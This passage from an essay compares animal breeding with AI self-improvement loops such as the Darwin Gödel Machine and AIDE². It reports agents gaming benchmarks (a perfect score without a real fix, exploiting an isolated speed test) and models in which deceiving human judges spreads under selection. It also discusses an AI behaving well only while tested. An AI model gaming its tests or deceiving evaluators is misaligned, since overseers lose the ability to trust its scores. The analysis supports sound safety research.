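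Selection also discards much of the generator's work in other loops. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs of 100 steps each. The best program was typically six edits away from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. About 30% of the lines that models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. This waste resembles that of natural selection, but the proposals could still be much better than chance.

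### The experiment that would separate them

A direct test would run four loops, combining two kinds of edits with two kinds of selection. In two of the loops, a language model would read an agent's failures and write changes. In the other two, the changes would be random. One loop in each pair would choose parents by score, and the other would choose at random among agents that still run. All four would start from the same agent and have the same budget.

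Existing studies cover parts of this design. Jiang, Ding and Zhu kept the informed edits and varied the selection. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) tests the edits in a system that looks for formulas to fit data. With selection unchanged, replacing the language model's changes with random ones made the formulas less accurate on both datasets tested. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) removes selection and studies how programs drift when a language model keeps rewriting them, not how much they improve.

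The table gives invented results for the full experiment, in benchmark points gained.

| Possible outcome | Random edits, no selection | Random edits, selection | Informed edits, no selection | Informed edits, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection does most of the work | 0 | 25 | 3 | 30 |
| Proposals do most of the work | 0 | 3 | 25 | 30 |
| Each adds a fixed amount | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Each needs the other | 0 | 1 | 3 | 30 |

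If selection produced most of the gain, Darwin's argument for crediting the breeder would extend to AI loops, since even random edits would do nearly as well. If proposals produced most of it, Gray's conditional would apply and selection would be nearly superfluous. If each added a fixed amount, selection would account for a third of the gain and proposals for two thirds, and Lewontin's objection to dividing credit would not apply to this loop. If each needed the other, credit could not be divided between them, as with the bricks and mortar in Lewontin's example.

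The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points on SWE-bench with its archive and 3 without it. If we treat the version without an archive as a loop without selection, these results fit only the outcomes in which selection produces most of the gain or in which proposing and selection each need the other. Those two outcomes differ only in the column for random edits with selection, and nobody has measured that case for this system.

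Random edits to a coding agent's harness would probably do badly, because random changes rarely repaired Lehman's short programs once these had several bugs, and a harness is far longer. With only 80 attempts, the gain would most likely require both good proposals and selection. But the answer depends on the budget, because random mutation and selection produced the eye, given enough time. An experimenter should therefore report the gains at several budgets. This would be more practical on Polyglot than on SWE-bench, because Zhang and colleagues estimated that testing an agent on 60 problems cost about $5 on Polyglot and about $350 on SWE-bench.

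The choice of random edits matters too. Changing characters at random breaks almost any program, so a language model's edits would easily do better. A more informative control would have the model write its edits after reading the failures of an unrelated agent. Those edits would be competent programming but would not be based on the failures of the agent being changed. If they did as well as edits that were, the model's contribution would come from general programming skill rather than from responding to what had gone wrong.

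If an experimenter runs 80 cycles with selection turned off but then reports the best agent's score, choosing that agent is itself selection. The fair figure is the average score of all the agents, or the score of one picked at random.

Even a perfect version of this experiment would not measure how much the people who wrote the benchmark contributed, because all four loops would use the same benchmark, and without it there would be no score to compare. Researchers could instead run the loop with benchmarks by different authors and test all the resulting agents on separate work that none of the authors had seen. The differences between those agents would show how much the choice of benchmark had mattered.

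## What changes when the selected system writes its own successors

A self-modifying agent writes its own successor, so when a loop picks it as a parent, selection acts on its skill at producing variants as well as on the variants themselves. A pigeon doesn't design its chicks, and a fancier who breeds from the bird with the widest tail doesn't change how mutation works. Whoever designs a benchmark for self-modifying agents can therefore influence how good they are at writing successors, as well as which agent wins.

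Suppose a company promotes the people who sell the most and lets them recruit the next intake of staff. After a few rounds, the quality of the staff depends heavily on how well good salespeople choose recruits, but the owner has only ever measured sales.

### Evolvability in nature

Biologists call a lineage's capacity to produce useful variation its evolvability. Richard Dawkins described the idea in a well-known 1989 essay, *The Evolution of Evolvability*, which grew out of his biomorph program for breeding shapes on a computer. Some shapes never appeared in the early version, however long he bred. After he added genes for segments (repeated body parts) and several kinds of symmetry, he could breed many more shapes, including rough letters of the alphabet.

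Dawkins suggested that something similar happened in nature. The first segmented animal may have survived no better than its neighbours, but its descendants could change by gaining, losing or altering segments. Over long periods, selection among lineages can favour ways of growing that make useful variants more likely.

Selection can also change the supply of mutations more quickly. Bacteria with faulty DNA repair mutate faster than others, and such a strain sometimes spreads because one of its extra mutations happens to help. Each new mutation is still no more likely to help than before. An agent that gets better at diagnosing its failures can direct more of its changes at fixing them.

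The quality of descendants can matter more than their number even when mutation is blind. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, describes an effect called "survival of the flattest", which experiments with viruses have confirmed. Suppose one type of virus makes three copies, but mutations ruin two of them. Another type makes only two copies, but its genes tolerate mutation better, so an average of 1.8 copies work. If the two types start in equal numbers, the type that makes fewer copies outnumbers the other by about 357 to 1 after ten generations.

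### Judging a bull by his daughters

Dairy farmers have long had to select bulls for the quality of their offspring, because bulls give no milk themselves. In progeny testing, breeders mate a young bull with many cows, wait for his daughters to grow up and calve, and compare their milk with that of other bulls' daughters. They then breed widely from the bulls whose daughters did best.

One daughter reveals little about her father, because she inherits a random half of his genes and the rest from her mother, and her yield also depends on her feed and health. If the daughters have different mothers and don't share an environment, the standard formula for the accuracy of the test is:

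accuracy = √(n ÷ (n + k)), where k = (4 − h²) ÷ h²

Here *n* is the number of daughters and *h*² is the heritability of milk yield, the share of the differences among cows that is due to inherited genes. Accuracy is the correlation between the bull's estimated and true genetic merit. If heritability is 0.3, the accuracy is about 0.54 with five daughters and 0.90 with fifty. The main drawback is the delay, since a bull is several years old before his daughters produce any milk.

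Progeny testing is the closest that breeding comes to selecting an agent for the successors it writes. A good bull passes on good genes, but it has no influence over which half of them each calf receives. An agent's descendants, by contrast, can do well because they inherited good code, because the agent changed that code skilfully, or both, and their scores alone don't distinguish these causes.

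### A tree of possible designs

In Harris's model, people control fitness, which is the amount of computing they give to a program's descendants. They might base this amount on how well the program does its work or on their impression of the program. Only the programs control which successors they propose, though people can refuse to run them.

In real loops, people also have some influence over the successors, because they choose the language model and usually write the instructions for making changes. The idea of neatly divided control fits best when a program has taken over most of that work.

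Biologists often model mutation as small random steps that later mutations can reverse. Harris instead uses a tree in which each program leads to the successors it might write, each with its own probability, and no line of descent returns to an earlier program. The tree could be very large, since the number of different programs that would fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, though nearly all of those programs would crash or do nothing useful.

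The amount of program *n* in the next generation is:

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Here *yₘ* is the amount of parent program *m*, *fₘ* is the fitness people give it, and *Qₙₘ* is the probability, determined by the program itself, that it writes *n* as its successor. The sum covers every possible parent. For example, if people give a program a fitness of 2, and it writes successor A with probability 3/4 and successor B with probability 1/4, then one unit of the program produces 1.5 units of A and 0.5 units of B.

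### The lineage exponent

In this model, a program's own fitness is a poor guide to its long-term success. Harris instead uses the lineage exponent, which is the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation in the long run:

gₙ = lim Zₙ(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

*Zₙ*(*s*) is the total amount of descendants that one unit of program *n* has after *s* generations. The exponent is the geometric mean, over all generations, of the average fitness within the lineage. In some cases it doesn't exist, because the lineage alternates between good and bad periods that get longer and longer.

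Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A test of the two original programs would favour A, and after one generation A's line is three times as large as B's. But B's line overtakes it in the third generation, and after ten generations B's line has grown to 512 while A's is still 3. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B.

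A descendant's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's exponent already reflects its best branch. If a branch's exponent falls below that of the original program, its share of the population eventually shrinks to nothing. Harris illustrates this with a program of fitness 1 that has two equally likely successors, with fitnesses of 1.5 and 0.5. Each later step raises or lowers fitness by half as much as the step before. A program that goes up to 1.5 and then down to 1.25 is fitter than the original, but its descendants can never exceed 1.5. The line that goes up every time approaches 2, so one downward step is enough to make the other line's share eventually shrink to nothing.

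### Why fitness can fall, and how locking prevents it

The biologist Ronald Fisher proved in 1930 that, without mutation, selection never lowers average fitness. The increase in each generation equals the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. This increase is the selection term of the Price equation when the trait is fitness itself. The equation's second term can be negative and large enough to cancel it.

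In Harris's simplest example, each program can write only one successor, and each successor is less fit than the program that wrote it. Fitness can then fall to zero, because there are never two programs to choose between. Even a capable program might write a worse successor, since, as Harris notes, a temporary loss may be a necessary step towards a later gain. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best line of descent included two such losses.

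Harris proves that the average fitness of the population approaches the highest value that programs in the tree can reach or get arbitrarily close to. The proof requires that fitness have an upper limit and that a condition called η-locking hold. Under η-locking, every program has at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies.

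The proof relies on locked copies preserving every gain. Suppose the limit is 2 and a program with a fitness of 1.9 appears. Its locked copies multiply by 1.9 every generation from then on, whatever happens to its other successors. Lines that stay below 1.9 become a shrinking share of the population. The same argument applies to a program with a fitness of 1.99 or 1.999, so the average fitness approaches 2.

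Enzyme chemists protect their gains in a similar way when they freeze a sample of the best gene before mutating it again. An archive of earlier agents does much the same for a self-improvement loop. But in Harris's model, the locking condition that guarantees maximum fitness also means that almost the whole population eventually consists of locked copies, which no longer redesign themselves.

A weaker condition guarantees much less. If every program has a probability of at least η of writing a successor as fit as itself, the geometric mean of the population's average fitness will eventually stay at or above roughly η times the maximum fitness. If η is 0.1 and the maximum is 2, that floor is only 0.2, and average fitness may rise and fall forever.

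Locking is also less effective if fitness has no upper limit. A new program could be so fit that its successors outnumber all earlier programs. If half of those successors are useless, about half the population will be useless too, even though average fitness is higher than ever.

### Rewarding a good impression

Harris also asks what happens if people allocate computing partly by the impression a program makes on them. A program's fitness is then the sum of what it gains from real capability and what it gains from deceiving the people who judge it. Programs pass on the two traits independently. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, the population evolves towards the maximum of both capability and deception.

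Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 4. A fully capable and honest program has a fitness of 10, while an equally capable deceiver has 14. If the two start in equal numbers and their successors inherit these traits unchanged, the deceivers outnumber the honest programs by about 29 to 1 after ten generations. This happens even if the judges want only capability, because they are also selecting for whatever makes a program look capable.

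Harris concludes that it may be safer to base reproduction on well-defined computational tasks than on human judgement. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tasks, but they would gain nothing by misleading a human judge.

The result depends on deception not reducing capability. If each unit of fitness gained from deception removed two units gained from capability, the fittest program would be honest. Harris assumes the two traits are independent and doesn't test this on real systems.

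High fitness doesn't guarantee safety. If usefulness to people is a smooth, bounded function of fitness, average usefulness stabilizes as fitness does. But if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, a population that is excellent on average may still be disastrous.

The model leaves out much that real AI systems can do. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions, respond to how people behave or change how they design successors after seeing how other programs have fared. They also can't combine code from two lineages. Existing loops already do some of these things. DarwinX merges agents that are good at different tasks, and the loop that Yan and colleagues built uses information from the whole population to write each change.

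Most of Harris's theorems describe what happens after an unlimited number of generations, while the loops in published experiments often stop at about 100 changes. The theorems show that selecting on fitness can fail to produce fit descendants, but not how often this happens in practice.

### How well an agent's score predicts its descendants'

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores on coding problems. Its developers, Zhang and colleagues, reasoned that modifying an agent is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent's score predicts its descendants' performance.

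Wang and colleagues ran three self-improving systems and examined the family trees of the resulting agents. For each agent, they took the highest average score among its descendants, excluding the agent itself, and calculated how closely it matched the measure the system had used to judge the agent's promise. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) used measures based on the agent's own performance. Their own Huxley-Gödel Machine used the performance of the agent's descendants.

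| System | Basis of the prediction | 60 SWE-bench problems | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | The agent's own performance | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own performance | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its descendants' performance | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The table's correlations give more weight to predictions based on more tests. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for, so an agent's own performance accounted for only 8% to 20% of the variation in how well its best descendant did. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's measure accounted for 61% on SWE-bench and 39% on Polyglot. Without the weighting, its correlations were 0.51 on SWE-bench and 0.87 on Polyglot, still higher than those of the other two systems.

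Predicting a family's success from its own scores could easily be circular, so Wang and colleagues left out the whole branch containing the best descendant and made the prediction from the other branches. This is like predicting the milk yield of a bull's best daughter from the yields of her half-sisters.

The correlations could be weak even if good coders are good at improving agents, because an agent's own score may come from only a few problems, and luck in such a score weakens any correlation. The descendants' measure combines many more tests, which makes it more accurate, just as a progeny test with fifty daughters is more accurate than one with five. The systems also gave some agents more descendants than others, and so more chances to produce a very good one. Even so, a loop has to choose parents by the scores it has, and a noisy score is a poor guide to which agents will produce good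 descendants.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley, who introduced the term "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants. It scores an agent by the share of tests taken by the agent's clade that the clade has passed. Suppose agent A passes 6 out of 10 tests and its two children pass 3 out of 10 each. Its clade has passed 12 out of 30, or 40%. Agent B passes only 4, but its children pass 6 and 8, so its clade has passed 60%. The loop usually picks B as the next parent, but the choice is partly random so that clades with few tests are sometimes chosen too.

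Choosing parents this way produced slightly better agents. From the same starting agent, which solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench problems, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and SICA 50%. Each gap between these three results is only two problems, and SICA ran into repeated errors partway through. On Polyglot, the scores were 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%, in the same order. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used less than half as much computing time as the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, partly because it doesn't have to finish testing a poor agent before moving on.

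In a larger run on all 500 problems in the set, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised an agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The final agent also solved 40.1% of problems not used in the selection, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor.

### Eight days without people

AIDE², a system from the company Weco, applies selection to a research agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that lasted eight days without human intervention. The research agent receives code and a score to improve, and it edits the code until it has used up a fixed budget. A second agent, in an outer loop, rewrites the research agent's own code.

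The system tested each version of the research agent on three kinds of task: training machine-learning models, solving puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving other agents' harnesses. The research agent could see one set of scores while it worked, but the outer loop evaluated it on a second set, from data the agent never saw. The loop kept a rewrite only if its average hidden score was the highest so far. Every version had the same budget, so none could win by using more resources.

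The outer loop produced 99 rewrites and kept seven. The research agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by the company's own research agent, which people had developed over two years. Two more runs kept two and four rewrites.

The best of 100 noisy grades is often partly due to luck, so Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final version matched or beat the company's agent on all four, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. But the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four.

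The final version divided its attempts among five broad strategies, whereas the first version had always built on its highest-scoring solution. It also gave the language model short summaries instead of the full history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. Some of its other features did nothing useful. One rule was meant to stop it from choosing solutions with lucky scores, but when the team replayed the rule on later runs, it never changed a choice. The rule may have survived only because it was introduced alongside a useful change, like some of the mutations in Chen and Arnold's enzyme.

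Selection also changed a trait that nobody was measuring. In a separate test, the agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, and Srikanth and colleagues then checked whether the programs were still faster as part of a larger computation. The first version of the agent exploited the isolated speed test without a matching real benefit in 55% of cases, compared with 32% for the last version and 39% for the company's agent. There were only 38 cases, so the last two figures differ by about three cases.

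One of the changes in the final version was a patch that stopped one task's scoring script from failing completely whenever a single test case failed. The patch fixed a real fault, which Srikanth and colleagues point out the system could have exploited instead. But it also meant that the people who wrote the script no longer fully determined how the task was scored, whereas a pigeon can't change how a judge scores it.

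### Did the improved agents get better at improving?

The eight-day run can't show what changes when the selected system writes its own successors, because the company's human-engineered agent, not the improved research agents, wrote all 99 rewrites. The run therefore resembles directed evolution with a skilled generator. It selected for research ability, which included improving other agents' harnesses, but that ability had no effect on the next rewrite.

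Srikanth and colleagues ran a separate experiment, which they call an ignition test, starting with the version from step 47. They did two sets of three runs, with 50 steps in each run. In one set, that version wrote the changes to its own code. In the other, the company's agent wrote them. The average final grades were almost identical, at 0.780 for the first set and 0.782 for the second.

The evolved agent reached roughly its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the company's agent. It may have found improvements faster, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to tell. In each run, luck affects both what the outer agent proposes and how the research agent scores, and they lacked the budget for many more runs.

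Even a clear win would have shown only that the evolved agent was a better improver than the company's agent. Testing whether selection had made it better than its own ancestor would have required having the first version write the changes as well. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiment made that kind of comparison, and the loop did better on SWE-bench when improved agents made the later changes. That is better evidence that agents can improve at writing successors, though it comes from a single benchmark run of each version.

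Theory doesn't answer the question either. Lo and Zhao let agents choose how many variants to test, but they keep the agents' skill at learning and searching the same in every generation. They leave the effects of improving that skill to future research.

### Credit for a generator nobody designed

People who set the criterion for selecting a self-modifying agent are also selecting what will generate its successors, often without examining it. The correlations Wang and colleagues found give a rough idea of how weak this selection is. If a loop picks an agent whose own performance is one standard deviation above average, a linear prediction puts its best descendant only 0.27 to 0.44 standard deviations above average.

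A rule based on an agent's own score is therefore close to what Darwin called unconscious selection, at least for the generator. The engineers want a good coder and may also get a good designer of coders. A rule based on descendants is closer to methodical selection, because the engineers are deliberately looking for agents that lead to better agents. If the resulting generator is good, the designers of the Huxley-Gödel Machine can more plausibly say they intended it than someone who only wrote a set of coding problems.

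A person can have considerable causal credit for an effect they didn't intend. Suppose one benchmark leads a loop to keep an agent whose edits help one time in five, while another leads it to keep one whose edits help one time in ten. If those rates hold for the next 50 edits, the first agent will produce about ten helpful edits and the second about five. The choice of benchmark made a difference of about five improvements, although the person who chose it had no idea what any of them would be. Mr Buckley likewise changed his Leicester sheep without intending to.

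In the experiments so far, selection could change only part of the generator. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and AIDE² rewrote the harness around the language model but left its weights unchanged, so much of the skill in writing changes still came from the people who had trained the model. Their contribution would be harder to trace if a loop also changed the weights or trained the next model.

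Darwin's architect had no influence over the cliff. Suppose instead that using one stone rather than another changed the cliff, so that more wedge-shaped stones fell the following year. The architect would then have helped cause the later stones to fit well, despite never having cut one. But if the architect had chosen stones only for this year's arch and didn't know the choice affected the cliff, it would be odd to call the architect the designer of next year's stones.

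## What selection misses when the test is imperfect

In the *Origin*, Darwin wrote that breeders can act only on "external and visible characters", whereas natural selection acts on "the whole machinery of life". He also warned that a breeder who keeps increasing one trait will almost certainly change others without meaning to, because some traits vary together. For example, pigeons with short beaks tend to have small feet.

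Benchmarks for AI agents can also miss side effects. If the people who write a benchmark can claim credit for the improvements it leads to, they may also be responsible for those side effects.

### Choosing hens by the cage

Egg producers often keep several hens in one cage, where the hens may peck one another to death. Farmers limit the damage by trimming the hens' beaks, which causes pain, and by dimming the lights. Choosing the hens that lay the most eggs doesn't necessarily help, because a hen's own egg count doesn't measure what she does to her neighbours.

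In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, describes an experiment in which he selected whole cages of hens instead of single birds. He housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Each cage held nine hens, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*.

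| Yearly figures | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed, including hens that died | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. At the old laying rate, a hen that lived 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs (0.52 × 348). A hen that laid at the new rate but died after 169 days would have laid only about 115.

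Muir also kept an unselected line for comparison, but in single cages, where 9.1% of the hens died. The experiment therefore can't rule out that better conditions explain some of the fall in deaths. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) reports a later trial that compared three lines in the same types of cage. Breeders had selected the third, a commercial line from the same original stock, for another 20 years on its performance in single cages.

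| Line | Egg production in single cages | Deaths by 58 weeks of age in 12-hen cages |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Highest | 89% |
| Group-selected | Middle | 20% |
| Unselected | Lowest | 54% |

The group-selected hens laid the most in the 12-hen cages, so a breeder who compared the lines only in single-hen cages would have picked the wrong one for a farm that keeps hens in groups. Fewer hens would die on a commercial farm than in the trial, because the trial used full light and left beaks untrimmed.

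A hen alone in a cage has no other hens to peck, so the breeders' test neither rewarded nor penalised aggression. Aggression can still increase if it comes with a trait that the test rewards. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites evidence that selecting hens for more eggs and earlier laying has made them more aggressive, although another study found that hens that use feed efficiently are less aggressive. Similarly, selecting pigs for fast, lean growth favoured animals prone to a stress disorder and to producing pale, soft meat.

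Selection can also backfire when animals compete in the same cage. Suppose *d* is the effect of a hen's genes on her own egg count, *s* is their effect on each cage-mate's, and *n* is the number of hens in the cage. The effect on the whole cage is:

total effect = d + (n − 1)s

Suppose a pushy hen in a cage of nine lays 20 extra eggs a year by taking the best place at the feeder, and each of the other eight lays 5 fewer as a result. The cage as a whole lays 20 fewer eggs (20 − 8 × 5 = −20), but a breeder who ranks individual hens will keep her. If all her successors are equally pushy, each gains 20 eggs from her own behaviour and loses 40 because of her neighbours'. The geneticist Bruce Griffing showed that selecting individuals can make animals treat one another worse when an animal's effect on its own yield (*d*) and its effect on each neighbour's (*s*) have opposite signs.

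Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, tested how much the choice of cage-mates matters. They selected two groups of quail for weight at 43 days, using the same statistical method and 16 birds per cage. Cage-mates had the same father in one group and came from different families in the other. Weight increased by 1.30 grams per round of selection among the relatives and by 0.13 grams among the others. The death rate was 6.6% among the relatives and 8.5% among the others.

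Housing relatives together helps because a bird with genes for bullying tends to have bullies as cage-mates, so its own weight reflects some of the harm those genes do. Each bird had little effect on any one cage-mate, but it had 15 of them. The team estimated that the genetic variance was 24.6 for birds' effects on their own weight and only 1.04 for their effects on each cage-mate. Summing the effect over all 15 multiplies its variance by 15², or 225, which raises it from 1.04 to 234.

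In both groups, people selected for weight, so the difference came from the test conditions. Likewise, a benchmark that runs each AI agent alone can't show whether an agent would slow down other agents on the same computers.

### Searching faster for the wrong thing

Muir needed years to breed his hens, while an AI self-improvement loop can try many variants in a day. Lo and Zhao use their model of adaptation to work out what happens when a fast search has the wrong target.

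In the model, each individual takes one of two actions, and the environment then determines which action succeeds for everyone. It's like a plant whose seeds suit either wet years or dry ones. Suppose a year is wet with probability *p*, and a fraction *f* of a lineage's seeds suit wet years. The lineage grows in proportion to *f* in wet years and 1 − *f* in dry years. A lineage with only wet-year seeds would die out in the first dry year. The lineage grows fastest in the long run when *f* = *p*, so if six years in ten are wet, six seeds in ten should suit wet years.

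Growth regret measures how much growth a lineage loses by behaving differently:

regret = p log(p ÷ f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − f))

Here log is the natural logarithm. If *p* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.4, the regret is 0.081, so the lineage grows about 8% less per generation than the best possible one. For small errors, doubling the error roughly quadruples the regret.

Lo and Zhao simulated a change in *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 in a population where one individual in 10,000 already had the new best behaviour. The table shows the average number of generations the population needed to remove 99% of its regret.

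| Type of adaptation | How behaviour changes | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Nobody learns, so the rare lineage has to take over | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap by learning and passes on the result | 22 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | Before learning, each generation also tries a variant that closes up to half of the gap | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, 5 variants | An evaluator keeps the best of five | 4.1 |
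| Agent-directed, 20 variants | An evaluator keeps the best of twenty | 3.7 |

The second type is named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Adding one variant saves about 16 generations, but going from 5 variants to 20 saves less than half a generation, because even the best variant can close only half the gap.

These results assume that the evaluator correctly identifies the best variant. Lo and Zhao then direct both search and learning at a wrong value of *f*. They prove that the agents approach the wrong target at the same long-run rate as they would the right one, and that trying more variants still speeds them up. The agents' true regret settles at the regret of the wrong target rather than falling to zero.

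The harm depends on where the wrong target lies. The next table applies the formula to three wrong targets. The best value is 0.6, and the agents start at 0.4, where their regret is 0.081. The last column estimates how long natural selection would take to bring the rare lineage with the right behaviour from one in 10,000 to half the population.

| Value that the test rewards | Agents' final regret | Generations for natural selection to correct it |
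|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.005 | About 1,800 |
| 0.8 | 0.105 | About 90 |
| 0.3 | 0.192 | About 50 |

A test that rewards 0.55 still removes about 94% of the regret, so an imperfect test can be much better than none. A test that rewards 0.3 makes the agents worse from the start. The error is hardest to notice when the test rewards 0.8, because the agents pass the best value on their way there. Their scores rise throughout, but the agents improve only at first and end up worse than they started. Stopping the search halfway would produce better agents than letting it finish.

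### Why slow natural selection can correct the error

In Lo and Zhao's model, natural selection continues while the agents search, and it depends on how many offspring individuals leave, not on their test scores. The rare lineage with the right behaviour therefore outgrows the agents that are improving towards the wrong target, so the population recovers even though the agents never recognise the mistake.

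Small errors take the longest to correct. When the test rewards 0.55, the right lineage grows only about 0.5% faster per generation, but the agents get close to the wrong target in about six generations.

This correction may not happen in an AI loop. The model has no mutation, so the correction works only if the right behaviour exists from the start and the wrong test does not eliminate it. In the model, the test affects how agents change but not which lineages survive. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, an agent that did the right thing but scored badly would probably have few descendants.

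Natural selection also doesn't necessarily favour what people want. In the model, the best behaviour is defined as whatever makes a lineage grow fastest, so natural selection can't favour the wrong behaviour. But Darwin wrote that people select for their own good and nature only for the good of the organism. If AI systems spread because they were hard to delete, that selection wouldn't depend on any benchmark, but it could easily favour systems that the benchmark's designers would have rejected.

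Lo and Zhao therefore want people to provide the independent check. They recommend testing improvements against real-world consequences before keeping them, and slowing or suspending the search if these checks can't keep up.

### When the system can know the test

When a farmer selects hens by egg count, a mutation that raises the count without helping the farmer arises by chance. A language model, however, may be able to read a benchmark's scoring code, or work out from past results what earns a high score, and write changes accordingly. Variation can then be aimed at the selection criterion rather than the purpose behind it.

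In one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a variant got a perfect score without fixing the fault it was meant to fix. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of false success was more common when they didn't hide the scoring functions.

A test that works well with blind variation may therefore fail with a generator that can represent the test. Suppose one random change in a thousand really improves an agent, and one in a million exploits a flaw in the test. Real improvements then outnumber false ones by 1,000 to 1. Now suppose a language model proposes real improvements one time in ten and exploits the flaw one time in twenty. A third of the changes that raise the score are now false improvements, although the test is the same.

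A high rate of successful proposals is a reason to credit the generator only if the successes are real, and passing a flawed benchmark doesn't by itself show that they are.

### Misleading a test without meaning to

A system that knows how people select might also hide traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich consider this objection to their view that domestication makes selfish AI unlikely. They agree that an already selfish agent that understood how people were judging it could be expected to subvert the process. But they reply that an intention to deceive seems to presuppose selfishness, so it can't explain how the selfishness arose.

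They add that the process would count as Darwinian only if the deception lasted for many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, and the designers never effectively selected against selfishness. They say nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this.

The charge of circularity works against an argument that starts by assuming a scheming agent, but not when a trait misleads the test by accident. The 2014 review by Muir and colleagues mentions a flighty strain of hens that panicked when disturbed. Their heart rate returned to normal sooner than that of a more docile line, which suggests that the docile hens may have been too frightened to move. A breeder who selected the stillest birds to get calm ones might end up with terrified ones.

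In Harris's model, deception spreads without any intent to deceive. The false success in the Darwin Gödel Machine likewise required only an edit that raised the score.

The commercial hens also come close to meeting Boudry and Friederich's second condition. People controlled the line's reproduction for 20 years, yet its hens still died in group cages at a far higher rate than those of the unselected line. The problem couldn't show up in single cages, and trimmed beaks and dim lights would have made it less obvious on farms. So a harmful trait can build up in a domesticated population without anyone effectively selecting against it.

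Boudry and Friederich could answer that pecking other hens is very different from seeking power over people, and that breeders can correct the problem once they measure it. In Muir's experiment, most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. But the correction worked because an aggressive hen pecks her neighbours whether or not anyone is measuring. A test can select the wrong trait without any intent to deceive, but an AI system that could recognise the improved test might deliberately behave well during it and differently afterwards, which would make the trait much harder to find.

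### Who answers for side effects

To the extent that the breeders' choices produced both the commercial line's high egg count and its aggression, the breeders are causally responsible for the resulting deaths as well as the eggs.

People usually deserve credit for a benefit because they aimed at it, but they can be to blame for a harm they didn't intend if they should have foreseen it and could have prevented it. Muir's group-selected hens, for example, also survived heat better than the other two lines, although he hadn't selected them for it. It would be odd to credit him with trying to breed a heat-tolerant hen. But if the hens had started dying on mildly warm days, a farmer could reasonably have asked why nobody had checked.

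Responsibility therefore grows with knowledge. A breeder who ranked hens individually before anyone understood social effects had a reasonable excuse. After Griffing's theory and Muir's experiment, a breeder who tests hens alone and sells them for group cages has a much weaker one. People who select AI agents by benchmark now know that an agent can get a perfect score without doing the job. They may be to blame for not checking for this, even if they couldn't have predicted which flaw an agent would exploit.

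Removing the visible sign of a problem may not solve it. Muir and colleagues discuss the idea of breeding hens that don't bathe in dust, so that farmers needn't provide dust baths. The hens might still want to bathe, and they would lose a way of controlling parasites. Muir and colleagues argue that science can help estimate such risks but can't decide which are acceptable to everyone affected. They ask people who make breeding decisions to consider animals' long-term health and welfare as well as a few profitable traits.

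The person who selects may not be the only one responsible. The hens died because breeders had selected them in single cages and other people then housed them in groups. If the breeders knew how farms would keep the hens, they and the people who housed them can both be fully responsible for the deaths. A researcher who publishes a benchmark for comparing coding agents isn't responsible for every later use of it. A company that uses the benchmark to choose agents for a hospital has to find out what it doesn't test.

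If a language model writes an edit that exploits a flaw in the test, the edit is one cause of the false score. But if the model can't be held accountable for its choices, the people who built the loop, ran it and released the result are still responsible. A more capable model can therefore weaken their claim to credit for the gains without reducing their responsibility for the harm.

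## How patent law, plant breeders' rights and science prizes credit selection

For almost a century, plant breeders have claimed legal rights in varieties they didn't design. Chemists can also patent enzymes whose useful mutations they didn't expect. Lawmakers, judges and prize committees have therefore had to decide when choosing among variants is enough to earn credit for the result. Their answers differ, but most give little credit to a person who only writes the selection test.

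### Plants that somebody found

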